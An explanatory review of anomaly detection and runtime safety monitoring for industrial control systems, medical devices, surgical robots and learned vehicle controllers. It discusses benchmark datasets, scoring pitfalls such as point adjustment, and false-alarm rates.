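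The team attacked actuators in a simulated power grid to avoid damaging real equipment. Models that included the commands limited the damage about ten times better than models of the sensor readings alone. The outcome also depended on the controller. One that reacted only to the present error left the grid's frequency far from its 60 hertz target, while one that also corrected accumulated past error brought the frequency back despite the attack.

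No threshold helps against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator, because he can report the readings that the model predicts while he manipulates the process as he likes. A residual test therefore needs some measurements that the attacker cannot change.

### Detectors learned from plant records

Many plants are too complicated to write equations for, and some equations apply only to part of a plant. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which builds on water balances, includes heating loops as a deliberate counterexample because a linear water balance does not hold there. Engineers can instead train a detector on records of normal operation. The detector may predict the next readings, or compress and reconstruct the current ones, and then treat the error as a residual.

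Researchers test most such detectors on a few public datasets. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) compares three of them, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* is the source of most figures in this table:

| Dataset | Process | Variables | Normal operation | Test period | Share of test records under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
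| SWaT | Water treatment testbed | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 12.1% |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 5.8% |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment, with simulated power generation | 86 | About 10 days | About 3 days | 4.0% |

These samples cover only a small part of a plant's operation. A week of normal operation includes no change of season and little maintenance. The number of attacks is also uncertain, since *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* counts 36 in SWaT and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41.

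Researchers also tend to remove difficult data before testing. In SWaT, the baselines of the chemical sensors shift by 18 standard deviations between records, so *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* leaves out those sensors, along with the first six hours of start-up. Including this data would probably make a detector raise false alarms almost constantly. But a plant owner who left out the same sensors would lose the measurements most likely to reveal an acid overdose, and a real plant still has to go through the start-up period that the test excluded.

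### How scoring inflates the results

Most papers summarise a detector with the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score is meant to indicate both few misses and few false alarms. However, many papers adjust the detector's output before calculating the score. Under a convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one record during an attack gets credit for every record in that attack.

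There is a sensible reason for this adjustment. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that at a power plant, it matters whether the detector caught an event, not how many times the anomaly score crossed the threshold. But adjustment can greatly change a detector's F1 score, which rises from 0.32 to 0.85 in a small example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022).

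The adjusted detection rate can easily mislead on SWaT, where one attack lasts about ten hours and accounts for roughly two thirds of all attack records. A detector that flags a single second of that attack gets credit for all ten hours, so its adjusted detection rate is about two thirds even if it misses every other attack. Each false alarm still counts only once.

A detector that assigns random scores can therefore look excellent. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) tested one that flagged only 0.17% of the records in WADI, and its adjusted F1 score was 0.96. On both SWaT and WADI, the random detector had a higher adjusted F1 score than the best real method in the study. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) proposes calculating precision before the adjustment, so that a detector still gets credit for catching an event but its precision isn't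 inflated.

Researchers have since introduced several replacement scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on six other benchmarks. None was easily inflated by a single random run, but some became unreliable if a researcher reported the best of several runs. On one popular score, the best of three random runs came close to the best real detector for a quarter of the series in the main benchmark. Scores based on the precision-recall curve were much more reliable.

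Another common practice is to choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on the test data, as *Position* (2024) does. This may be fair when comparing methods, but a plant owner has to choose a threshold before the attacks happen.

Even a fairly calculated F1 score may not show how many false alarms a detector raises. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues in August 2026, reports results for 11 detectors on SWaT without point adjustment and with thresholds chosen on separate data. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours, had an F1 score of 0.876 and missed 14% of attack records. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that looks for departures from the usual correlations, scored 0.813 and missed 31%.

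These averages imply false-positive rates of about 1.5% per one-second record for local outlier factor and 0.14% for PCA. Over a day of normal operation, local outlier factor would flag roughly 1,300 seconds and PCA about 120. Local outlier factor has the better F1 score despite producing about ten times as many false positives. The score hardly reflects this difference because 12% of the records are attacks, far more than in a real plant. If one record in 100,000 were an attack, PCA's precision would fall from about 99% to 0.5%.

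### Wrong labels and contaminated records

A false-alarm count also depends on the accuracy of the attack labels. The labels for WADI come from a separate timetable, and *DKD-KAN* (2026) reports that this timetable records some attacks incorrectly. If it lists an attack at the wrong time, an alarm raised during the actual attack would count as false.

Alarms can be wrongly counted as false positives even when the labeled attack times are correct. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* reports seven independent false positives in the first stage of SWaT, but six were responses to attacks on other stages or alarms that outlasted an attack. In the second stage, four of five were real false alarms, so labeling does not explain all the false positives.

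A single label for all attacks also hides how much they differ. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, measured drifts, sudden jumps, oscillations, repetition and switching in windows of 60 records. Jumps were larger in attack windows than in normal ones in HAI, but much smaller in SWaT, which is consistent with frozen sensors. A detector of sudden changes might therefore do well on HAI but miss many of the attacks in SWaT.

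When the team used a standard classifier to identify the type of behaviour instead of only separating attacks from normal operation, its average F1 score on SWaT fell from 85% to 38%. They caution that this task is harder and its labels were improvised, so the drop does not prove that the simpler test hides failures.

Training records can be wrong too, for instance if someone leaves an attack in them by mistake. When Ozbek and colleagues added 1% attack records to the training data, the F1 score of local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to 0.398, and the scores of three other detectors fell by half or more. PCA's F1 score did not fall by more than 0.045 in any of their tests.

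The difference makes sense because local outlier factor compares each new record with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few attacks stored there can make similar attacks look ordinary. PCA summarises all the records together, and 1% of them changes the summary very little. But the experiment probably exaggerates the danger of leaving attacks in the training data. For most of the detectors, the team split the records at random, so an attack record in the training data could come from within a second or two of one in the test data. An overlooked attack of a different kind from those being tested might do much less harm.

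### Evidence from running plants

None of these studies reports how many alarms operators received over months of live operation at a commercial plant, which is the figure a plant owner most needs. Urbina and colleagues analysed a recording from the water utility. Blakely's study of a sodium facility also used recorded data, and its figure of three false alarms a day is a limit he set.

Blakely's comparison does show that performance depends heavily on the kind of detector. A plain limit alarm raised no false alarms on the sodium facility, but it missed nearly everything except the most extreme disturbances. A detector based only on how fast readings change could not detect a sensor shifted by a constant amount, and it scored frozen sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones. When he replayed old readings in place of live ones, the best detector in every family had a detection rate of zero,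 to two decimal places, on both the simulator and the real facility.

The closest evidence we have to live use comes from the SWaT testbed. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes detectors that check physical rules while the testbed runs. In normal operation after a 2017 hacking contest, the researchers saw no false alarms from one of the detectors. A few motorised valves occasionally failed, but the researchers did not count the resulting alarms as false because the detectors cannot distinguish a broken valve from an attack. That is a reasonable choice for safety, since a valve that ignores its commands is dangerous whatever the cause. An operator who counted only attacks as true alarms would report a higher false-alarm rate from the same log.

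## How can a monitor tell an unsafe command from one that is only unusual?

A driverless car is following a van at 40 miles an hour when the van stops suddenly, and the controller commands full braking. The car has braked that hard only twice in a year of records, so the detector gives the command a very high anomaly score, even though it is the right command. If the detector blocks it or switches to a fallback controller that brakes more gently, the car hits the van.

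An insulin pump might deliver its usual overnight dose to a patient whose blood glucose is already low and falling. The pump has issued this command thousands of times, so the anomaly score is close to zero. But more insulin lowers the glucose further, and the patient may have a seizure or lose consciousness.

No threshold on the anomaly score can separate safe commands from unsafe ones if a safe but unusual command scores higher than an unsafe one. The monitor also needs information about the machine's current state and what the command will do in that state. Researchers have supplied this information through written rules, models of the machine and examples of simulated failures. They have also tried passing each alarm to a second program that checks whether the deviation matters.

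### Hazard rules for an insulin pump

An artificial pancreas regulates blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes, a controller calculates an insulin rate, and a pump delivers the insulin. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a monitor that sits between the controller and the pump.

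The monitor treats every command as one of four actions: increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin. It describes the patient's state by the glucose level and the insulin on board, which is insulin the pump has delivered but that has not finished acting. It also tracks whether each is rising or falling.

Engineers and clinicians write the rules in four steps. They list the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, such as too much insulin. They choose measurable quantities that bear on those hazards. A program can then list every combination of state and action, and the experts or a simulation mark the combinations that could end in a hazard. The result for the artificial pancreas is 12 rules, one of which covers the overnight dose:

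*If glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is above a limit β and not falling, then keeping the present insulin rate is unsafe.*

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues showed in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the same steps work for a car following another car. Two of their six driving rules classify not braking as unsafe when the time gap to the car ahead is below a limit and the cars are getting closer. One applies when the closing speed is growing and the other when it is steady, and each has its own limit. No rule forbids braking in that situation, so the monitor allows the emergency stop behind the van, no matter how rare it is. But the rules only distinguish braking from accelerating, so the monitor would also allow braking that is too weak.

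### Learning the limits from failures

The experts do not need to know the limit β, which differs between patients. Zhou and colleagues learned it from simulated failures. They connected two controllers to two patient simulators and ran 882 simulations of about 12 hours for each of 20 simulated patients. In each run they introduced a fault, for instance by freezing one of the controller's variables or forcing it to its maximum. They labelled a period as hazardous if a standard index of glucose risk was high and still rising.

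Suppose keeping the insulin rate unchanged led to dangerously low glucose in three faulty runs, when the insulin on board was 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 units. An insulin-on-board limit of 2.5 units would miss the first run. A limit of 1.0 would catch all three but would also flag many harmless commands. The best limit is just below 2.1, which still catches all three but flags fewer harmless commands.

To find it automatically, the team defined r as the insulin on board minus β and searched for the β that minimises the average of this loss over the hazardous runs, while keeping r at zero or above:

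loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

The loss is about 1.2 at r = 2, where the limit is looser than necessary, and about 5.4 at r = −2, where the limit misses a known hazard. This steers the search toward a limit close to the data but strongly discourages one that goes past it.

When a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it before it reaches the pump. It cuts the insulin to zero if the hazard is too much insulin and increases the dose if the hazard is too little. It keeps correcting commands until the patient's state is safe again. Each check takes about a quarter of a millisecond, which is negligible in a five-minute cycle.

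The team compared these rules with other monitors that used the same corrections. In the table, the false-negative rate is the share of hazardous cases that a monitor missed, and each pair of figures gives the results on the two simulators:

| Monitor | False-positive rate per reading | False-negative rate per reading | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
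| Rules with learned limits | 1% or less on both | under 1%; 2% | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 8%; 20% | under 1% on both | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 5%; 1% | 3%; 45% | 39.0% | 177 |
| One-step glucose forecast | 2%; 1% | 33%; under 1% | 4.3% | 123 |

The last column is direct evidence that false alarms can hurt people when a device acts on them automatically. The decision tree missed almost nothing and gave the earliest warnings, but it prevented fewer hazards than the rules and created 28 times as many new ones.

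On average, the rules flagged a hazard about two hours before it occurred, but they failed to prevent 46% of the hazards. The team attributes this partly to the only means of correction being the pump, which can withhold insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered.

For the three patients with separately listed results, the false-positive rate was between 0.5% and 0.8% per reading. False alarms occurred in 12% of harmless runs on one simulator and 10% on the other. Each run has 150 readings, so if false positives at 0.7% were independent, about 65% of harmless runs would contain at least one. The false positives therefore probably came in bursts. At the observed rate per run, a patient would have an unnecessary intervention about every four or five days. But every run contained a fault, even those that ended harmlessly, so the rate for a healthy controller could be quite different.

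The method's main drawback is that it needs data from failures. With limits learned from fault-free data alone, the monitor gave no warning of a hazard in 9% of the simulations. The method also needs data from the individual patient. For the same three patients, the monitor missed 21% to 28% of hazardous cases with limits learned from a whole population, compared with 2% or less with personal limits.

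The monitor also relies on the glucose sensor, so a false reading can cause errors in both the monitor and the controller. The simulated patients never ate or exercised during a run, although meals and exercise are two of the main causes of unexpected changes in real glucose levels. The later paper on driving and insulin also reports a test on data from a clinical trial of 168 patients. This test is closer to real life, but recorded data cannot show what would have happened if the monitor had changed a dose.

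### Putting the rules inside a neural network

A neural network can learn to flag unsafe insulin commands from labelled examples without any rules. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether adding the rules during training would make such a network harder to fool. They added a penalty that grows when the network's answer disagrees with the 12 rules:

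loss = ordinary loss + w × |network's answer − rules' answer|

The rules' output is 1 if any rule flags the command and 0 otherwise, and the weight w sets how much the rules count. Training pushes the network's output towards that of the rules, but the finished network can still give a different result.

On clean data, the rules raised a simple network's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.91 on one simulator and from 0.71 to 0.82 on the other. They lowered the score of an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence of readings, from 0.93 to 0.86 and from 0.95 to 0.90. The rules alone scored only 0.73 and 0.56, and they had no learned limits on insulin on board, which suggests that such limits contribute a lot to the success of a rule-based monitor.

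The benefit appeared when the researchers added random noise to the sensor readings and, in a separate test, made small, calculated changes to readings and commands to mislead the network. In one example, a change barely visible on a graph turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with more than 99.9% confidence.

The researchers measured the share of verdicts that flipped after each disturbance. Training with the rules reduced this share by up to 22.2% on average for random noise and up to 54.2% for the calculated changes. This share means little without the F1 score, because a monitor that always gives the same verdict would have no flips. The rule-trained networks also had higher F1 scores than the ordinary ones under disturbance.

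This trade-off is reasonable for a medical device, where sensor noise is certain. If the inputs were reliably clean, the plain LSTM would be the better choice based on these figures.

### Predicting what the command will do

To write rules, an expert has to foresee each dangerous combination. If engineers have a good model of the machine, the monitor can instead predict the result of a command before the machine carries it out, and block the command if that result would break a safety limit. A residual test can't do this because it has to wait for the next measurement.

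The one-step glucose forecast in the table above works this way, and it prevented only 4.3% of hazards. It looks five minutes ahead, but insulin takes hours to act, so by the time it predicts dangerous glucose, it is usually too late to do much. The approach suits machines whose commands cause harm almost immediately.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, built a monitor for RAVEN II, a surgical research robot whose controller sends a new command to the motors every millisecond. On the advice of surgeons, they defined a command as unsafe if it would make the instrument's tip jump more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds.

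For each command, the monitor solves equations for the motors and joints to estimate where the arm will be one step later. To save time, it models only the three of the arm's seven joints that mostly determine the position of the tip. Computing one step takes an average of 0.011 milliseconds, about 1% of the time available.

The team used 600 fault-free runs to set limits on motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed that 99.8% to 99.9% of normal values stay below. If those percentages apply to individual readings, each limit alone would raise one or two false alarms a second at 1,000 commands a second. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when all three quantities exceed their limits at the same time. This prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the three were independent, because a fast-moving arm tends to exceed several limits at once.

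The team tested the monitor in simulated runs with two kinds of fault. They altered either the surgeon's instructions or the commands to the motors, and compared the monitor with the robot's own safety checks, which apply fixed limits to each motor command:

| What the team altered | Detector | Detection rate per run | False-positive rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's instructions (1,925 runs) | Prediction | 89.8% | 12.4% |
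| | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands (1,361 runs) | Prediction | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

Prediction caught many more dangerous jumps, and did so before the arm moved. But it raised more false alarms, more than twice as many for altered motor commands. Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise the result as an average accuracy of 90%, which does not show this increase.

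One likely cause of the false alarms is that the monitor predicts only one step ahead. The team found that the robot's normal feedback control corrects small errors unless they last longer than about 64 milliseconds, so a command that looks alarming for one millisecond may do no harm. Also, in the harmless runs in this test, someone had tampered with the robot without causing a jump. Ordinary surgery might produce fewer false alarms, but the experiment did not measure that.

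The monitor does not need a list of dangerous situations, but it does need an accurate model of the robot, which the team tuned by hand. It cannot detect harm that occurs without a sudden jump. A smooth movement in the wrong direction could cut an artery without exceeding any of the three limits, because the model does not include the patient.

### Training on simulated failures

When a learned controller steers by camera, whether a command is safe depends on how the controller will respond to the next images. Nobody can write that response as a formula, so equations for the machine are not enough. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, dealt with this by running the controller in a simulator and recording which situations end in failure.

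In one example, a small aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres a second, and failure means leaving the runway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

The researchers computed every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds under this controller. Engineers call this set the backward reachable tube. The calculation gives each state x a value V, the aircraft's smallest distance from the runway edge along its path. V is negative if the aircraft crosses the edge.

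Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres from the edge and points 20 degrees outwards. It is moving sideways at 1.7 metres a second, so it will leave the runway in 2.3 seconds unless it turns. If TaxiNet reads the image correctly, the aircraft turns back, perhaps after coming within a metre of the edge, and V is 1. If TaxiNet mistakes a painted marking for the centreline, the aircraft keeps going and V is negative.

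Simulating every path separately would be slow, so the computation works backwards in time. If d(x) is the distance to the edge now, and x′ is the state the aircraft will be in after a short time Δt, then:

V(x, t) = min( d(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

At the end of the eight seconds, V is the current distance. The calculation then works backwards in time, using the values from one step to compute the next, until V covers the whole period. Gupta and colleagues solve a continuous version of this equation on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states. They need the controller's command in each state to find x′, so they render the camera image for each grid point in a flight simulator and feed it to TaxiNet.

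They repeated this for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of weather, which required about 12 million images. They then drew 20,000 random states for each of the 12 conditions and labelled each image unsafe if its state lay inside the tube. They used these 240,000 labelled images to train a classifier that must classify new images without access to the aircraft's true position.

This labelling separates unsafe from merely unusual better than two common alternatives. One labels an image as anomalous when TaxiNet's estimate is badly wrong, but the researchers found that the aircraft recovered from some large errors, while some small errors grew until the aircraft left the runway. The other trains five versions of TaxiNet and raises an alarm when they disagree, but they disagreed in some states near the middle of the runway where nothing went wrong and agreed on wrong answers in other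 states.

The classifier detected between 90% and 97% of unsafe images from a time of day and two airports that were not in its training data. Images taken near the runway's edge are usually dangerous by day, but the classifier classified a similar image as safe at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet find its position.

The researchers report accuracy instead of a false-positive rate, but their figures allow an estimate. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of unsafe images flagged and the share of safe images passed. At San Francisco, in one type of weather, the classifier flagged 90.3% of unsafe images and had an accuracy of 89.7%, so it must have passed less than 89.7% of safe images. Its false-positive rate there was therefore above 10%. At the other airports, the rate was roughly 1% to 4% if about a quarter of the images were unsafe. At 25 images a second, even a 1% rate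 would produce a false alarm every four seconds on average.

The system can tolerate this because each alarm slows the aircraft by only 0.01 metres a second. In one test case, the share of states that lead to failure fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, a reduction of less than a third. This may be due as much to the weak response as to the detector, since stopping the aircraft would take 500 flagged images, or 20 seconds at 25 images a second. A stronger response would save more aircraft but make each false alarm more disruptive.

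Running the classifier reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 cycles a second. The larger drawback is the computation needed before deployment, which grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the machine. A grid with six quantities instead of three would have about a trillion points. The tube is also specific to one controller, so retraining TaxiNet would make the old labels unreliable.

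The classifier's mistakes clustered near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have opposite outcomes. It also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines. The lines confused TaxiNet, but none of the training runways had them, so the classifier had never seen the kind of failure they caused. Labelling images by outcome solves the problem of flagging unusual but harmless ones, but the classifier still depends on its designers to simulate the right conditions.

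### Checking each alarm a second time

A factory that wants to monitor a robot may have no hazard rules or simulator, but it does have demonstrations of the task, and an ordinary anomaly detector can learn from those. But such a detector also raises an alarm when someone walks past in the background. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a system that monitors robots that have learned a task by imitating people. FIDeL keeps the ordinary detector and adds a filter that discards alarms about harmless events.

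FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and compares them with patches stored from successful demonstrations. It looks for the best-matching moment in the demonstrations, so a robot does not look abnormal just because it works slowly. The anomaly score is the total difference that remains after the best match. FIDeL sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, using held-out demonstrations.

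FIDeL calls a vision-language model (a neural network that can answer questions about images) only after an alarm. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the patches that look most unusual. It classifies the deviation as harmless or a failure. For example, the robot should continue despite loose screws on the workbench but stop for a dropped soldering iron.

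Rolland and colleagues tested their detector on a soldering task run by a learned controller. Without the filter, the share of normal observations that the detector correctly passed fell by 23% when they counted harmless deviations as normal instead of as anomalies. With the filter, the system detected 85.8% of failure observations and passed 74.8% of harmless ones.

That still leaves a false-positive rate of about 25% per observation. The filter improves the detector, but this rate is far too high for a robot that stops at every alarm to run a production line unattended. FIDeL was 17.38% more accurate at detecting failures than existing systems on the researchers' own set of ten household and industrial tasks. That comparison is between whole systems, so some of the gain may come from a better anomaly score rather than the filter.

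FIDeL needs no examples of failure and at most a few dozen demonstrations, so it takes much less work to set up than a monitor based on hazard rules or reachability. Running it takes a lot of computation because its vision-language model has seven billion parameters, and the researchers warn that frequent false alarms would slow the system down. If the robot has to wait for the model's answer, even a correctly discarded alarm causes a delay.

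The filter can also discard a true alarm, which happened a few times in the soldering test. It would help with a rare but correct manoeuvre, provided the model classifies it as correct. But it cannot add an alarm that the first detector did not raise, so a dangerous command that looks routine never reaches it. FIDeL has particular trouble with tasks where order matters. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, every image may match some moment in a successful demonstration.

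## How is a learned controller compared with its own normal behaviour?

Hazard rules, simulated failures and accurate models of the machine help a monitor separate unsafe commands from merely unusual ones. Many owners of learned controllers have none of these, but they do have recordings of the controller at work, which can serve as a baseline.

Suppose a small robot vehicle drives along office corridors. A camera takes a picture, a neural network turns it into a steering command, the wheels turn, and the next picture shows the result. A detector can compare any of four things with the recordings:

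| What the detector compares | A fault it could catch | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How the software runs | A bug makes the steering program skip a step | The program runs as usual but computes the wrong angle |
| The input | Mud covers half the lens | An ordinary picture leads to a wrong command |
| The command, given the input | The controller steers straight on at a right-hand bend | The wheels ignore a correct command |
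| The change that follows the command | The wheels slip on a wet floor | The controller steers at a wall and the vehicle obeys |

An owner could run several of these detectors side by side, although each would add its own false alarms.

### Messages inside the software

Monitoring how software runs comes directly from intrusion detection. Programs use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as reading a file or sending a message. A program that repeats the same job makes its calls in much the same order, so an unfamiliar order may mean an intruder has taken over the program.

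*Thread Homeostasis* (Alsharnouby and Somayaji, 2019) adapted this method to a self-driving car platform. The platform ran on QNX, a safety-certified operating system in which many small processes work together by passing messages. Most QNX system calls are messages, so the detector profiles short sequences of calls and messages for each thread (a part of a program that runs on its own).

A simple version of the method works as follows. A steering thread repeats four steps: receive a picture, read the speed, send a command, wait. The baseline is every run of three consecutive steps that occurs in normal operation, and here there are only four:

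- receive, read, send
- read, send, wait
- send, wait, receive
- wait, receive, read

If a bug makes the thread skip the speed reading once, the detector finds two sequences that are not in the baseline, "wait, receive, send" and "receive, send, wait", so the anomaly score is two.

Alsharnouby and Somayaji build the profiles while the manufacturer tests the software, then freeze them before the product goes into use. They argue that manufacturers test safety-critical software so much that the test records should cover its normal behaviour. On a busy self-driving system, the detector used an average of 1.2% of processor time and 4.5 megabytes of memory. They also claim very low false-positive rates.

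Their argument about testing is hard to reconcile with their reason for building the detector: nobody can test complex software on every combination of inputs. If real traffic produces combinations that the tests left out, some harmless ones will probably produce new message sequences too. Alsharnouby and Somayaji describe an earlier project with the same philosophy, which modelled a distributed system's network messages from its test phase. The model worked very well on artificial records, but the researchers could not show that it worked as well on real ones, which were more complex than they expected.

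A typical neural network controller does the same arithmetic on every picture, so the messages around it come in the same order whether it steers left or right. Monitoring execution can reveal a crash, a stalled program or tampering, but not a bad decision by the network.

### Reconstructing the input

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then reproduce the input from them. For anomaly detection, engineers train it only on normal data. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the input and the reproduction.

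For the corridor vehicle, the few numbers might capture where the walls are, whether a door is open and how bright the lights are. None captures a ladder on the floor, because the training pictures had no ladders. The autoencoder therefore outputs an empty corridor, and the error is large where the ladder is. If four pixels have brightness 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 and the reproduction has 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.37, nearly all of it from the third pixel.

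This works only if the network reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a flexible autoencoder sometimes reproduces them well, and that reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability that something is wrong. An autoencoder that looks at one picture at a time also misses timing faults, such as a camera link that delays every picture by half a second, because each picture is still an ordinary view of a corridor.

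### Checking the command and its result

In *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018) built two detectors for a real vehicle that drove along corridors. One checks the steering command against the camera image, and the other checks the next image against the command.

The command detector comes from training two networks against each other. The discriminator receives an image and a steering command and returns a number called the energy, which is the squared difference between that command and the steering the network itself would predict from the image. The generator proposes steering commands for the same image. With E for the energy and m for a fixed margin, the discriminator learns by minimising:

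loss = E(driver's command) + max(0, m − E(generated command))

Training the discriminator lowers the energy of the human driver's command and raises the energy of the generated command, up to a set limit m. Meanwhile, the generator learns to produce commands with low energy. As these commands become more plausible, the discriminator has to learn finer distinctions.

Only the discriminator runs on the vehicle. It computes the energy of steering commands spaced evenly across the whole range and finds the one with the lowest energy. If that command is 0.20 at a right-hand bend and the controller commands 0.00, the deviation is 0.20. The detector raises an alarm if the deviation exceeds the threshold.

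The discriminator is in effect a second learned controller, and an alarm means that the two disagree. The discriminator may fail in a corridor unfamiliar to both, much as the five versions of TaxiNet sometimes gave the same wrong answer about the runway.

The other detector is a residual test that uses a learned model of images instead of equations. A video-prediction network takes the last four images and the steering commands and predicts the next image. It does this for each of 15 possible steering commands, and the detector compares the 15 predictions with the image that actually arrives. If the controller commanded a right turn but the image looks most like the prediction for driving straight, the vehicle has probably not turned, perhaps because the floor is slippery or a motor has failed.

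To test both detectors, a person overrode the controller and drove the vehicle into a wall, once by turning right too late and once by turning left too early. The researchers gave the command detector the person's bad commands as if the controller had issued them. They gave the other detector the controller's correct commands with the images from the crash, as if the vehicle had not followed them. Both detectors raised an alarm during the late right turn. The researchers also tested both detectors on public recordings of ordinary driving in clear daytime weather. The individual drives and images they presented illustrate how the detectors work but are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

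### Controllers that change their own inputs

Recent work has focused on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. A common test is LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently. At each step, the controller receives eight numbers (position, speed, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground) and fires one of three engines or none.

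A lander's commands determine where it will be a moment later, and so what its sensors will read, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. If an engine keeps firing when it should not, the lander drifts and tilts into positions it has never been in. From then on its readings look abnormal, even though the sensors are working and the controller may be responding sensibly.

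It is hard to define a baseline for a learned controller because retraining can change its normal behaviour. Suppose engineers retrain a controller and the new version approaches the landing pad from the left instead of the right. Its landings may be just as good, but a detector fitted to the old version will flag the whole approach.

Most of these detectors therefore examine transitions, each made up of a state, a command and the next state. Researchers usually rate the detectors by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

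### A guaranteed detection rate

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses five autoencoders to judge whether a transition resembles those from training. Each autoencoder reconstructs the next state with the current state as context, and does so less accurately when that pair of states was rare in training.

To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues run the controller for further normal steps and sort the reconstruction errors from smallest to largest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five new errors are at or above the threshold. The researchers state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

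Suppose δ is 0.05 and five autoencoders each give one error for each of 1,000 normal steps, or 5,000 errors in total. The threshold is the 250th smallest error, so about 95% of normal errors are above it too. With a single autoencoder, the detector would flag about 95% of harmless transitions. Requiring all five to agree would lower this to 77% if their errors were independent, but the detector would also catch fewer anomalies that look almost normal.

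The guarantee is therefore much weaker than it sounds, because the sorted list contains no anomalies and so cannot establish what share of them will exceed the threshold. A single autoencoder achieves the guaranteed detection rate if anomalies produce errors at least as large as those of normal transitions, but flagging 95% of all transitions at random would detect just as many anomalies. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, which is one reason they use several autoencoders.

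Their experiments are more informative than the guarantee. In each of four simulated tasks, they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the commands and 500 with altered physics. In the pendulum task, for example, gravity ranged from 0.1 to 50 instead of the usual 10. The detector's average AUROC for the altered episodes was between 0.73 and 0.81 across the four tasks, which was better than two earlier detectors, PEDM and DEXTER. But DEXTER did better in three of the four tasks when only the commands were disturbed. The researchers do not give a false-positive rate for any particular δ.

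### Two features instead of 794

DEXTER calculates 794 statistics for each sensor over a short window of readings. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading x is to the nine before it:

similarity = s × e^(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of (x − earlier reading)²

The constants s and σ set the scale. With windows of only four readings, s = 1.5 and σ = 1, some invented examples show how the features complement each other:

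| Readings | Mean | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.47 |
| Shifted: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.47 |
| Noisy: 1.0, 1.8, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

The shift changes only the mean, while the noise changes only the similarity. For each sensor, an isolation forest scores how easily a few random cuts separate the new pair of mean and similarity values from the normal pairs. DEEDEE averages these scores over all sensors. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

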